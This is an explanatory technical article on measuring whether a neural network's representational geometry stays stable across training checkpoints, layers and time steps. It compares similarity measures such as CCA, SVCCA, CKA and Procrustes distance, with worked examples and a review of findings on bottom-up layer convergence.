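# Testing whether a neural network's internal geometry is stable across training checkpoints, layers and recurrent time steps

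## What internal geometry is and how two snapshots of it are compared

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing a series of intermediate lists of numbers, called *activations*. The activations that one input produces at one place in the network form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A thousand inputs give a thousand points. The network's internal geometry, or *representational geometry*, is how these points are arranged relative to one another, including the distances and angles between them, the directions along which they differ, and the number of dimensions they fill.

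Researchers were studying this geometry before modern deep learning. In 1991 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a cloud of points spreads most, to follow the internal state of a small network as it read a sentence word by word (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Later researchers have compared the geometry of two networks, or of a network and a brain. They have also compared a network with itself, to find out whether the arrangement of points stays the same as the network trains, as an input passes from layer to layer, or as the network works through a sequence.

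### Layers, checkpoints and time steps

A network consists of *layers*. In the simplest kind, each layer takes in a vector, multiplies it by a table of numbers called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry and passes the result to the next layer. Each entry of the result is the activation of one *neuron*. The weights usually start out random. Training shows the network examples and adjusts the weights slightly, many thousands of times, to reduce its errors. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. A researcher can later run any input through the network as it was at any checkpoint.

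A *recurrent network* reads a sequence one element at a time. At each *time step*, it combines the new element with its *hidden state*, a vector carried over from the previous step, to produce the next hidden state. It uses the same weights at every step. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), for years the standard recurrent network for language, adds learned gates that control how much of the old state to keep at each update.

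The *transformer*, the design behind current language models, processes all the words of a text together. In each layer, an attention module moves information between word positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector, the *residual stream*. Barez and colleagues write the residual stream after any layer as the initial vector for the word plus the sum of everything the components have added so far. The vector after layer 10 is therefore the vector after layer 9 plus a correction, which gives some reason to expect the two layers to share a coordinate system. A *looped transformer* applies one block of layers several times in a row, and each application is called a *pass*.

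### The activation matrix and the three comparisons

To compare two states of a network, a researcher runs a fixed set of inputs through it and records the activations at one place. The result is an *activation matrix* $X$, with one row for each of the $n$ inputs and one column for each of the $p$ neurons. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of comparison methods, defines a *representation* as this matrix, as does most of the field.

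The table can be read by row or by column. Each row gives one input's position in the space of neurons. Each column lists one neuron's responses to all the inputs. For the purposes of analysis, *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) treats that list as the neuron, and a layer as the space of all response patterns that can be built by adding its neurons' columns in various proportions. Both readings depend on the inputs. Raghu and colleagues chose real images over arbitrary ones because they wanted to know how a network represents the data it is meant for. A geometry that is stable on photographs of animals may be unstable on photographs of street signs.

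Given two such tables, $X$ and $Y$, with the same inputs in the same order, three comparisons of a network with itself are possible.

In a checkpoint comparison, the inputs and the layer are the same and the weights differ. $X$ comes from, say, training step 10,000 and $Y$ from step 20,000.

In a layer comparison, $X$ and $Y$ come from different depths of one network, with the same inputs and weights. The two tables may have different numbers of columns.

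In a time-step comparison, each row corresponds to one sequence, and $X$ and $Y$ hold the hidden states after, for example, the tenth and eleventh words. The weights are again the same, but the network receives a new word between the two snapshots, so a difference between $X$ and $Y$ mixes the effect of that word with whatever the network does to its own state. Looped transformers avoid this mixing because no new words arrive between passes.

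### Why matching neurons one by one can fail

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) explains that subtracting one table from the other, neuron by neuron, is a poor way to compare two separate networks, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary. Shuffling the columns of $X$ gives a table that differs greatly from the original, although nothing of interest has changed.

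Shuffling neurons is the mildest of the changes that leave a network's function intact. Suppose a layer with activations $X$ feeds a next layer with weights $W$, which works from the product $XW$. If we replace $X$ by $XA$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix (a rotation, a stretch, a shear), and $W$ by $A^{-1}W$, the product stays the same. Each neuron may now respond quite differently, but the network computes the same function. Raghu and colleagues show something similar in a toy experiment. They trained two small networks from different random starts on the same regression problem and plotted the most active neurons of each. The two sets of curves look unrelated, but after a linear alignment of the two layers, the leading pairs of curves are almost identical, up to a sign.

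The case for matching neurons is stronger within a single network, because neuron 12 at one checkpoint is still neuron 12 at the next and training moves the weights in small steps. Even so, the network's representation of the same input can drift. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained an image classifier on a series of tasks and, after each one, ran the same held-out images from the first task through it. With experience replay, which mixes stored examples from old tasks into the training on new ones, the classifier stayed good at the first task, but the activation vectors of individual images moved further from their old positions with every task. The pattern of similarities *between* images was much more stable. Si and Qin also trained a recurrent network on 18 cognitive tasks in sequence. Its accuracy on earlier tasks was almost always at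 least 95 percent, while the correlation between its old and new hidden-state trajectories fell to 0.59 at the largest separation.

Whether the geometry of these networks changed depends on which differences count. A measure is *invariant* to a kind of change if making that change leaves the score the same. Klabunde and colleagues list six kinds that recur in the literature. The mildest is reordering the neurons. The second is rotations together with reflections, which include reorderings as a special case, and the third is uniform scaling, which multiplies every activation by the same factor. Invertible linear maps include all of these and add uneven stretching and shearing. Shifting the whole cloud of points by a constant vector is a separate kind, and affine maps combine such shifts with invertible linear maps. A measure cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by a change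 it is invariant to, so choosing a measure also means choosing what counts as "the same geometry".

### Four measures

In the formulas below, each column has had its mean subtracted, so the cloud of points is centred on the origin. Shifting the whole cloud therefore doesn't change the result of any of the four formulas.

*Mean cosine similarity* compares each input's vector $x_i$ in one table with the same input's vector $y_i$ in the other, and averages over inputs:

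$$\text{cos}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i\cdot y_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert y_i\rVert}$$

The score is 1 if every vector points the same way as before, 0 if the vectors are on average at right angles to their earlier directions, and −1 if all have reversed. It is unaffected only by changes in the vectors' lengths, so any rotation of the cloud lowers it. The two tables must have the same number of columns.

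*Canonical correlation analysis*, or CCA, starts by looking for a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the pair already found, and so on until the narrower table has no directions left. The usual summary is the average of these correlations:

$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \text{corr}(Xw_i,\;Yv_i),\qquad \text{CCA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i$$

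where $p$ is the number of columns in the narrower table. In the derivation of Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, the calculation first rescales each cloud until it has equal variance in every direction, and only then lines the two up. All information about stretching disappears in the rescaling. CCA thus ignores every invertible linear map. Two refinements, SVCCA and projection weighting, reduce the influence of directions that carry little of the activity.

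*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, takes a detour through pairs of inputs. For each table, compute the dot product of every row with every other row. This gives an $n$-by-$n$ table of how similar the network makes each pair of inputs, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two similarity tables, each treated as one long vector. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, who brought the measure to neural networks, give a shorter equivalent for the linear version:

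$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Rotating a cloud of points doesn't change its dot products, and uniform scaling cancels in the fraction, so neither changes linear CKA, though uneven stretching can. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA resembles CCA with each pair of directions weighted by the variance that pair explains.

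*Procrustes distance* rotates (and if necessary reflects) one cloud until it fits the other as well as it can, and reports the mismatch that remains:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F=\sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*}$$

$Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The measure is a distance, so 0 means a perfect match. It ignores rotation but, as *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) points out, it is sensitive to overall scale. A version that reports an angle instead of a length is unaffected by scale.

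Williams and colleagues prove that Procrustes distance satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. This matters for long training runs because the distance between the first and last checkpoints cannot exceed the sum of the distances between successive checkpoints. CKA and average CCA, in their usual form, do not always satisfy the inequality, but the arccosine of the average canonical correlation does.

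### Four points, worked through

Suppose a layer with two neurons produces the activation vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) for four inputs. These points form a square standing on its corner. We change this square in four ways.

| Change to the four points | Mean cosine | CCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate all by 90 degrees | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stretch the first axis by 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 2.83 |
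| Enlarge everything by 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Second and third inputs trade places | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

After the rotation, each vector is at right angles to its old direction, so mean cosine similarity drops to 0, the score expected for two unrelated sets of vectors. The other three measures do not change.

The stretch moves the first two points out to (3, 0) and (−3, 0). For CKA, $Y^{\top}X$ has 6 and 2 on its diagonal, and their squares add up to 40. The denominator is $\sqrt{8}\times\sqrt{328}$, about 51.2, so CKA is 40 divided by 51.2, or 0.78. CCA stays at 1 because its rescaling removes the stretch. Mean cosine similarity also stays at 1, but only because all four points sit on the axes, where stretching changes their length but not their direction. A fifth point at (1, 1) would have turned by 27 degrees. Procrustes distance is 2.83, which is hard to interpret on its own because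 it grows with the number of inputs and the size of the activations. The angular version gives 27 degrees here and zero for the uniform enlargement in the third row.

All four measures respond to the last change, as they should, because swapping the positions of two inputs alters the similarities between inputs in a way that no rotation or stretch can undo.

So whether the geometry "was stable" in the first two rows depends on the measure. If one paper reports a cosine of 0 between two checkpoints and another reports a CKA of 1, they may be describing the same change.

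### Which differences should count

Raghu and colleagues argued that a comparison should ignore every invertible linear map, because the next layer can always undo one. Kornblith and colleagues objected that this discards too much information. Gradient descent, the standard training method, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a representation changes how it trains from then on, even if it can still support the same outputs.

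They also proved that once a layer has at least as many neurons as the test set has inputs, any measure with this invariance gives the same score whatever the representation. A small case shows why. Stretching, shearing and shifting can carry any three points in a plane that do not lie on a line onto any other three such points, so CCA on three inputs and two neurons is always 1. CCA comparisons therefore need many more inputs than neurons to be informative.

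Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks (a standard design for images) that differed only in their random starting weights, then tried to match each layer of one network to the corresponding layer of another. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3 percent of the time, and average CCA 1.4 percent. On transformers, though, all the measures did reasonably well, and a version of CCA was among the best. The results are therefore strong evidence against CCA for wide convolutional layers but rather weak evidence against it elsewhere. They also come from separately trained networks, and it is presumably easier to match a network to its own earlier checkpoint.

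When a network is compared with itself, it also matters whether the part that reads the activations has changed. Later layers keep training between checkpoints, so if the code in layer 5 has rotated, the weights of layer 6 may have rotated with it, and the output need not change. The weights can't compensate in this way between time steps, because the same weights act on the hidden state at every step. Rotating the hidden state by 90 degrees will therefore generally change the output, even though CCA and CKA are both 1. The same problem affects a *linear probe*, a simple classifier or regression trained to read some quantity from the activations, if it stays fixed while the network changes. On the four points, a probe that reads the first coordinate gives 1, −1, 0, 0 before the rotation and 0, 0, −1, 1 after it. Barez and colleagues note that probes trained at one checkpoint degrade at another.

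The residual stream makes mean cosine similarity a more sensible measure for comparing transformer layers than it would otherwise be. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) computed both cosine similarity and CKA between each layer and the last in a small vision transformer, and found that the two rose together. Since rotation lowers cosine similarity but does not change CKA, they infer that there is little or no rotation from layer to layer. This suggests that it is useful to report two measures with different invariances and look at the gap between them. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) uses the same two measures on models for tabular data, with CKA for the overall structure and cosine similarity for the direction of individual samples.

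### What researchers hope to learn

Comparing checkpoints may help show when a computation formed. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a model is a snapshot of a process and that a science of AI has to explain why a behaviour developed, which the finished weights alone do not reveal. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, criticises his own field's reliance on final checkpoints for the same reason. If a layer's representation halfway through training already matches its final one, the layer's computation is probably in place by then. This is not certain, because a high similarity score can hide a loss of information. Completely flattening the second axis of the stretched square makes the third and fourth inputs indistinguishable, yet linear CKA between the stretched and flattened squares is still 0.99.

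Comparing snapshots can also show how long a finding lasts. Biderman and colleagues observe that most studies tracing a behaviour to particular components examine one model, often at one checkpoint. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation that holds at one checkpoint may fail at others, and that the components carrying out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists. Stable performance therefore does not prove that a network's internals are stable. Stable internals are also not always desirable. When Si and Qin added a penalty that held the representation of the first task in place, the network kept its accuracy on that task but learned new tasks less well. They caution that the penalty may also have obstructed learning in other ways.

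Researchers also want to know whether a network that applies many layers, time steps or passes keeps refining its answer or finishes early and changes little afterward. Kornblith and colleagues found a clear example of finishing early when they built convolutional networks with each layer repeated two, four or eight times. In the deepest version, CKA showed that more than half of the layers had nearly the same representation as the last one. When they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

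## Image classifiers and LSTM language models: which layers settle first

In 2017 Raghu and colleagues saved checkpoints of two image classifiers throughout training and compared every layer at every checkpoint with the layers of the finished network. The layers nearest the input came to resemble their final form first, and the higher layers followed roughly in order. Researchers call this pattern *bottom-up convergence*, where the bottom is the input end. Later studies also found it in LSTMs and transformers, with exceptions. The evidence for this order is stronger than the evidence that a layer has finished learning its part of the computation once it stops changing.

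### SVCCA and the image classifiers

The result relies on singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which adds a pruning step before ordinary CCA. For each of the two clouds of points, a singular value decomposition finds the directions along which the points vary and orders them from most to least variable. SVCCA keeps only as many of the top directions as it needs to account for 99 percent of the variation. It then runs CCA on those directions and takes the plain average of the correlations $\rho_i$, as before.

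Raghu and colleagues explain the pruning with an example. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layer B has 200, of which 50 match A perfectly and 150 are noise. Layer C also has 200, of which 50 match A perfectly and 150 hold useful information that A lacks. Plain CCA gives 50 correlations of 1 whether A is compared with B or with C, although A captures everything of interest in B and only part of C. If the noise in B is small, pruning removes it and leaves only the 50 dimensions that match A, which distinguishes B from C.

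SVCCA's pruning assumes that directions with little variation matter little. An experiment by Raghu and colleagues gives some support for this. In a layer of 512 neurons, they kept only the 25 leading directions that SVCCA had found by comparing two separately trained networks, and the classifier was nearly as accurate as before, without retraining. Pruning also makes the SVCCA score slightly sensitive to rescaling. Plain CCA gives a score of exactly 1 when it compares a layer's activations before and after batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each neuron's activations. The SVCCA score is slightly lower because the rescaling changes which directions make up the 99 percent of variation that SVCCA keeps.

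The two classifiers were a convolutional network and a residual network, in which skip connections add a layer's input to its output. Both learned to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. A convolutional layer applies the same set of filters at every position in an image. Raghu and colleagues compared such a layer with itself at another checkpoint by treating each filter as one neuron and each position in each image as a separate input. A layer with a 32-by-32 grid of positions contributes 1,024 rows per image, which helps because CCA needs many more rows than columns.

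A grid of scores compared the layers at each stage of training with the layers at the end of training. Layers near the input were the first to grow more similar to their final form. The very top layers did not follow this order, perhaps because the labels constrain them most directly.

Raghu and colleagues used this pattern to design a training method called *freeze training*. Each layer stops updating at a point in training proportional to its depth, so in a ten-layer network the third layer stops after 30 percent of training. In the residual network, they froze whole blocks of layers this way. Training computes weight changes from the output downwards, so this calculation can skip the lowest layers once they are frozen. Over ten runs of each network, freezing saved computation and improved accuracy on new images. They likened the method to early stopping, which ends training before a network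 overfits, but with a different stopping point for each layer.

Later systems replace the fixed timetable with rules that adapt to the training run. *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) describes Egeria, which freezes layers according to their training progress, and SmartFRZ, which uses an attention mechanism to choose them. Some researchers have also proposed storing the outputs of frozen layers, which would save the forward computation as well.

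### Directions that settle and directions that drift

An average correlation can hide that part of a layer has settled while another part is still changing, so Morcos and colleagues looked at the individual correlations between a layer at each training step and the same layer at the end of training. In all the CIFAR-10 image classifiers and LSTM language models they studied, many correlations were still changing well after the network's performance had reached its final level.

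To test whether the same directions stayed unsettled throughout training, the researchers compared a layer at an early step with the same layer halfway through training. They then followed the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched directions through the rest of the run. The best-matched directions stayed closely correlated with the layer, while the worst-matched ones quickly lost their correlation. Some of this contrast comes from the selection, since the first group was chosen for matching at the halfway point. But the selection didn't guarantee that those directions would keep matching afterwards, so their later stability is a real finding.

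Morcos and colleagues call the stable directions signal and the drifting ones noise, and they consider the noise unnecessary for good performance. The experiment does not quite establish this. Accuracy stayed flat, so the later changes did not improve the answers, but the drifting directions could still have carried useful information. A more direct test would be to remove those directions and measure the change in accuracy.

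A layer can also keep learning while performance stays flat. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) froze the deep layers of a network and let the first layer train. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, stayed flat, while a measure of feature learning in the first layer kept rising. When the deep layers were unfrozen in the middle of a run, the loss began to fall. One trainable layer directly after the first was enough to remove the plateau, but one next to the output was not. The first layer's learning had not reduced the loss, at least in part because the later layers could not adapt to it. This set-up is artificial, but it suggests that changes in a layer after accuracy levels off may not be noise.

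The split between stable and drifting directions led Morcos and colleagues to a new summary score. If most of the drifting directions are unimportant, a plain average gives them too much say and underestimates the similarity. *Projection weighting* counts each direction in proportion to how much of the layer's activity it accounts for:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_i=\sum_j\left|\langle h_i,z_j\rangle\right|,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\tilde{\alpha}_i}{\sum_k\tilde{\alpha}_k},\qquad d(X,Y)=1-\sum_i\alpha_i\,\rho_i$$

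Here $z_j$ is the list of neuron $j$'s responses to all the inputs, and $h_i$ is the corresponding list for the $i$-th canonical direction in $X$, scaled to length 1. A direction gets a large weight if many neurons' responses correlate strongly with it.

Suppose a layer has ten directions. Two each have a weight of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.95 with the final layer, and the other eight each have a weight of 0.025 and a correlation of 0.2. The plain average correlation is 0.35, which suggests that the layer is far from converged, but the weighted average is 0.80.

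Morcos and colleagues tested the score on artificial data with 200 neurons, where they knew how many dimensions two representations shared. As the share of noise grew, the plain average fell, SVCCA fell less, and the weighted average hardly changed. However, they had made the noise smaller than the signal, arguing that trained networks look like that. The test therefore relies on the same assumption as the weighting, and a small but important direction would still get little weight. The weights also come only from $X$, so swapping $X$ and $Y$ or stretching $X$ can change the score. Projection weighting thus loses some of the invariance that led researchers to choose CCA.

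### LSTM language models

Raghu and colleagues had already reported bottom-up convergence in a stacked LSTM, in which each recurrent layer feeds the next. They trained it on the Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words that was then a common test for language models. Using projection weighting, Morcos and colleagues found the same order in shallow LSTMs trained on the Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, a somewhat larger collection of Wikipedia articles, and in a deeper LSTM trained on WikiText-2. The result for the deeper network changed noticeably when they used the plain average instead.

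Repeating the comparison with cosine and Euclidean distance also gave the bottom-up order, with more noise. Both measures are sensitive to rotation, so the order in the LSTMs can't result from CCA's invariance to invertible linear maps.

Saphra and Lopez (2018) reported an exception in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*. They trained a two-layer LSTM for 50 passes through 227 million words of Wikipedia and, after each pass, compared each layer with its final form. The lower layer settled slightly after the upper one. Saphra and Lopez suggest that their much larger training set made the difference, because the network had already seen plenty of data by the first measurement.

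That explanation is plausible. One pass through their corpus covers about as much text as two hundred passes through the Penn Treebank, so any bottom-up phase in the first few million words would have ended before their first measurement. They also used SVCCA without projection weighting, and the choice of average affected the result in the deeper LSTM of Morcos and colleagues. The network has only two layers and the gap between them is small, so this is weak evidence of a reversed order. It does show that bottom-up convergence may be absent, or at least invisible, in a network trained on a lot of data.

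Saphra and Lopez also compared their network with small LSTMs trained to predict the part of speech, semantic category or topic of the next word. In the lower recurrent layer, similarity to all of these networks first fell and then rose. They think the layer begins with simple properties useful for every such task, then loses them before developing a more specialised structure. If so, a low layer's early state does not always approximate its final one.

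### Transformers

The first evidence from transformers came from fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a specific task. *AutoFreeze* (2021) reports SVCCA scores for the language model BERT, measured five times per pass through each of two text-classification datasets, and finds that earlier layers settled before later ones. However, BERT had already undergone long pretraining, so its layers began much closer to their final state than those of a new network.

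*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) provides the best evidence for pretraining itself. It studies five models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. It uses linear CKA to compare what each layer's attention and feed-forward modules add to the residual stream at each checkpoint with what they add at the last one. Earlier layers settled faster at every model size. A fifth of the way through training, the average CKA score in the largest model was about 0.8 for feed-forward modules and 0.7 for attention, against about 0.5 in the two smallest. The larger models scored higher because more of their later layers settled early.

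Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe nearly all layers of the 2.8-billion-parameter model as stable by that point, but a CKA of 0.7 or 0.8 still allows considerable change. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) applied a stricter test to the three smallest of these models. ITDA builds a dictionary of activation patterns for a layer at each checkpoint and compares the dictionaries. Before training ended, only the first two layers reached a similarity of 1 with the final checkpoint, both in the last third of the run. Just before the end, the scores fell from each layer to the next. Lower layers settle first by both measures, but the timing differs greatly. Model size may explain part of the gap, since the dictionary study stopped at 410 million parameters and smaller models settle more slowly.

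The weights can show a similar order. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) tracks the cosine distance between each layer's weights and their final values in a three-layer transformer that learns to predict the output of a random-number generator. The embedding, the table that turns each input symbol into a vector, became usable first, and then the deeper layers began to change faster. In a second run, the network had already been trained on a simpler generator. Its embedding was usable almost at once, and the deeper layers adapted right away. This suggests that one reason layers converge from the bottom up is that an upper layer cannot settle while the vectors it receives keep changing. However, the deeper layers in the second run had also been trained already, so the embedding alone may not explain the faster learning.

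A recent result seems to point the other way. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small transformers on eight tasks, such as sorting and addition, and measured the effective rank of each layer. It dropped sharply early in training and then recovered. In all 32 combinations of task and model examined layer by layer, the drop was largest near the output and smallest near the input. Billa takes this as evidence against the idea that features build from the bottom up.

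The two findings are compatible. The drop in effective rank measures how strongly a layer reorganises early in training, while similarity to the last checkpoint indicates how much change remains. A layer near the output may therefore reorganise first and most, yet be the last to reach its final form. Billa's result is still evidence against the simple account in which the upper layers change little until the lower ones have settled.

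### Whether a settled layer is a finished one

Part of the original result could come from the measure, CCA. A purely linear first layer with an invertible weight matrix $A$ before training and $B$ after it would produce activations $XA$ and then $XB$ on images $X$. Since $XB$ is $XA$ multiplied by the invertible matrix $A^{-1}B$, CCA between them is 1, and the layer would appear to have settled before training began.

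Real first layers are not linear, and SVCCA's pruning breaks the exact equality. But images pass through fewer operations that could distort them before reaching a layer near the input than before reaching a much higher one, so the lower layer's score is likely to start higher. It is therefore important to know each layer's score at step 0 and how much of the remaining gap it has closed. This objection is strongest for the image classifiers. It is weaker for the LSTMs, where cosine distance gave the same order, and does not apply to the weights of the random-number transformer.

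Small gradients are another possible cause. The gradient determines how far and in which direction training moves each weight. *Layer-Specific Adaptive Learning Rates for Deep Networks* (Singh, De and colleagues, 2015) described the standard concern of the time, that gradients shrink as they pass back from the output, so the layers near the input learn slowly. This slow learning can look like bottom-up convergence, because a layer that hardly changes resembles its final form from the start and so appears to settle first on a plot of similarity to the last checkpoint.

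*Which Layer is Learning Faster?* argues that shallow layers learn faster because the loss has flatter minima with respect to their weights, which makes their gradients steadier and more reliable in pointing towards a good solution. Shallow layers also tend to learn the low-frequency parts of the target function, those that change slowly as the input changes, and networks are known to learn these first.

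Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, point out that some of the explanations for why shallow layers settle first contradict each other. They consider it unclear whether these layers stop because they have reached their best state or because gradients no longer reach them. They also cite findings that deep layers move far from their random starting weights while shallow ones stay close, which fits the gradient explanation. Depth alone does not determine which layers take larger steps. In the deep networks of *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, the deeper layers took steps 200 to 3,800 times smaller than the first layer.

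The training schedule can also make a layer look settled when it isn't. Saphra and Lopez cut the learning rate, which scales every weight change, to a quarter whenever the loss on held-out text rose. After each cut, all layers change more slowly, even those that have not converged. And because each layer is compared with itself at the last checkpoint, every layer scores 1 at the end of the run, even if the run ended too soon.

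Freezing a layer avoids these problems because it tests whether the rest of the network can do without further changes to that layer. Erdogan, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2025), in *LayerLock*, did this systematically with a 16-layer transformer that learns to fill in the hidden parts of video clips. They recorded its final loss after 14,000 training steps, then repeated the training with all layers up to the 3rd, 6th, 9th or 12th frozen at different points between steps 2,000 and 12,000, and compared the final losses with the original. They could freeze shallower blocks earlier without harming the final loss. In a much larger model, gradual freezing kept action-recognition accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of that from ordinary training.

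This is good evidence that lower layers can stop training early, but weaker evidence that they settle before the upper ones. Freezing up to layer 12 also freezes layers 1 to 3 and leaves far fewer weights to train, so it would probably raise the loss more than freezing only layers 1 to 3, even if all 16 layers settled at the same rate. Freezing three layers at a time, at different depths, would separate the effect of depth from the effect of the number of frozen layers. The layers above a frozen block can also adjust to its flaws, so a freeze can be harmless even if the block has not settled.

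Whether a layer is good enough to freeze also depends on the data. *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* (2026) studies continued pretraining, in which a trained language model is trained further on text from a new domain. It recommends updating the shallow half of the network and freezing the deep half, the reverse of freeze training. The shallow layers proved more sensitive to disturbance. The paper interprets this as a sign that they can absorb new material, while the deep layers carry out the task and are worth preserving.

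## When a similarity score and a network's behaviour disagree

Several groups have tested similarity measures by altering a representation in a way that has a known effect on behaviour, then checking whether the score responds. The standard measures fail these tests in two ways. A score can stay near 1 when a layer loses information that a classifier needs, and it can fall towards 0 when a classifier can still extract everything it could before.

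### More neurons than inputs

Kornblith and colleagues give a short proof that CCA becomes uninformative once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Let $X$ and $Y$ be any two activation matrices with $n$ linearly independent rows and $p\geq n$ columns. Add $p-n$ rows to $X$, all independent and at right angles to the existing ones, to make a square invertible matrix $X'$. Do the same to $Y$. Then

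$$A=X'^{-1}Y'\quad\text{is invertible, and}\quad XA=Y.$$

An invertible linear map therefore turns $X$ into $Y$, whatever the two contain. A measure that is unaffected by such maps must give $X$ and $Y$ the same perfect score it gives $Y$ compared with itself. On 2,000 sentences, a layer of 4,096 neurons would get a CCA score of 1 when compared with its own random initial state.

Using more inputs gradually reduces the problem. For two unrelated representations with $p$ neurons each, measured on $n$ inputs, the average squared canonical correlation is $p/(n-1)$, so a layer of 512 neurons needs about 5,000 inputs to bring it down to 0.1. SVCCA's pruning also helps because it lowers $p$.

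### Deleting directions

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed that a similarity measure should be *sensitive* to changes that affect what a network can do and *specific* enough to ignore changes that do not. To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those that carry the least variation, and measured how well a linear probe could still classify sentence sentiment as they deleted more. They counted the damage as detectable once the measured distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

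Linear CKA reached that threshold only after Ding and colleagues had deleted 97 percent of the components, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 percent. Guessing gives 50 percent. Procrustes distance reached the threshold with about 85 percent of components deleted and accuracy at 70 percent, and projection-weighted CCA with about 55 percent deleted and accuracy at 75 percent. Ding and colleagues attribute CKA's result to its formula, which depends on the squares of a cloud's spread in each direction, so the few widest directions determine the score.

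Projection-weighted CCA failed the specificity test: it measured a greater distance between the layer 7s of two BERTs trained from different seeds than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same BERT. This failure matters less when comparing a network with itself, since the seed is the same. The 97 percent figure also probably overstates CKA's weakness for such comparisons, because neighbouring checkpoints are usually much more similar than networks trained from different seeds, so a smaller change could be detectable.

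Ding and colleagues then dropped the threshold and used rank correlations to test whether, in each set, representations farther from the most accurate one also differed more from it in accuracy.

| What varied between the models | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
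| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on sentences that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance is the most consistent measure, by a small margin. The last two rows matter more for claims of stability. All the distances in those rows were computed on ordinary inputs, and they barely predict accuracy on unusual ones. A high similarity score on ordinary text therefore doesn't rule out a change in how the network handles other text.

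*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets. Two of its six tests compare scores with differences in predictions. The other four use representations that should differ, such as those from networks trained on correct labels and networks trained on random ones. In the test closest to comparing a network with itself, similarity should fall as the distance between two of its layers grows. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which uses the benchmark, describes the performance of similarity measures as very dependent on the task, so there is no single best measure.

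### Moving a few points

CKA can also fall when nothing of importance has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when some of the points in a cloud move away together and the others stay put. If a single point that started at $\hat{x}$ moves ever further in any direction, their theorem implies

$$\text{CKA}\;\to\;\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\text{mean}\,\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{PR},\qquad PR=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

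where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal directions of the original cloud. $PR$, the *participation ratio*, is a version of effective rank. In the four-point square used earlier, moving any one corner far away lowers CKA towards 0.47. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 25 and a point of average length, the limit is 0.0005, although 9,999 points have not moved.

Davari and colleagues moved the points of a whole class in an image classifier's last hidden layer, in a direction that did not cross the boundaries of a linear classifier. The linear classifier sorted more than 90 percent of the images correctly before and after the move, but CKA dropped to nearly 0. Moving a single image's point had the same effect, but only at a very large distance.

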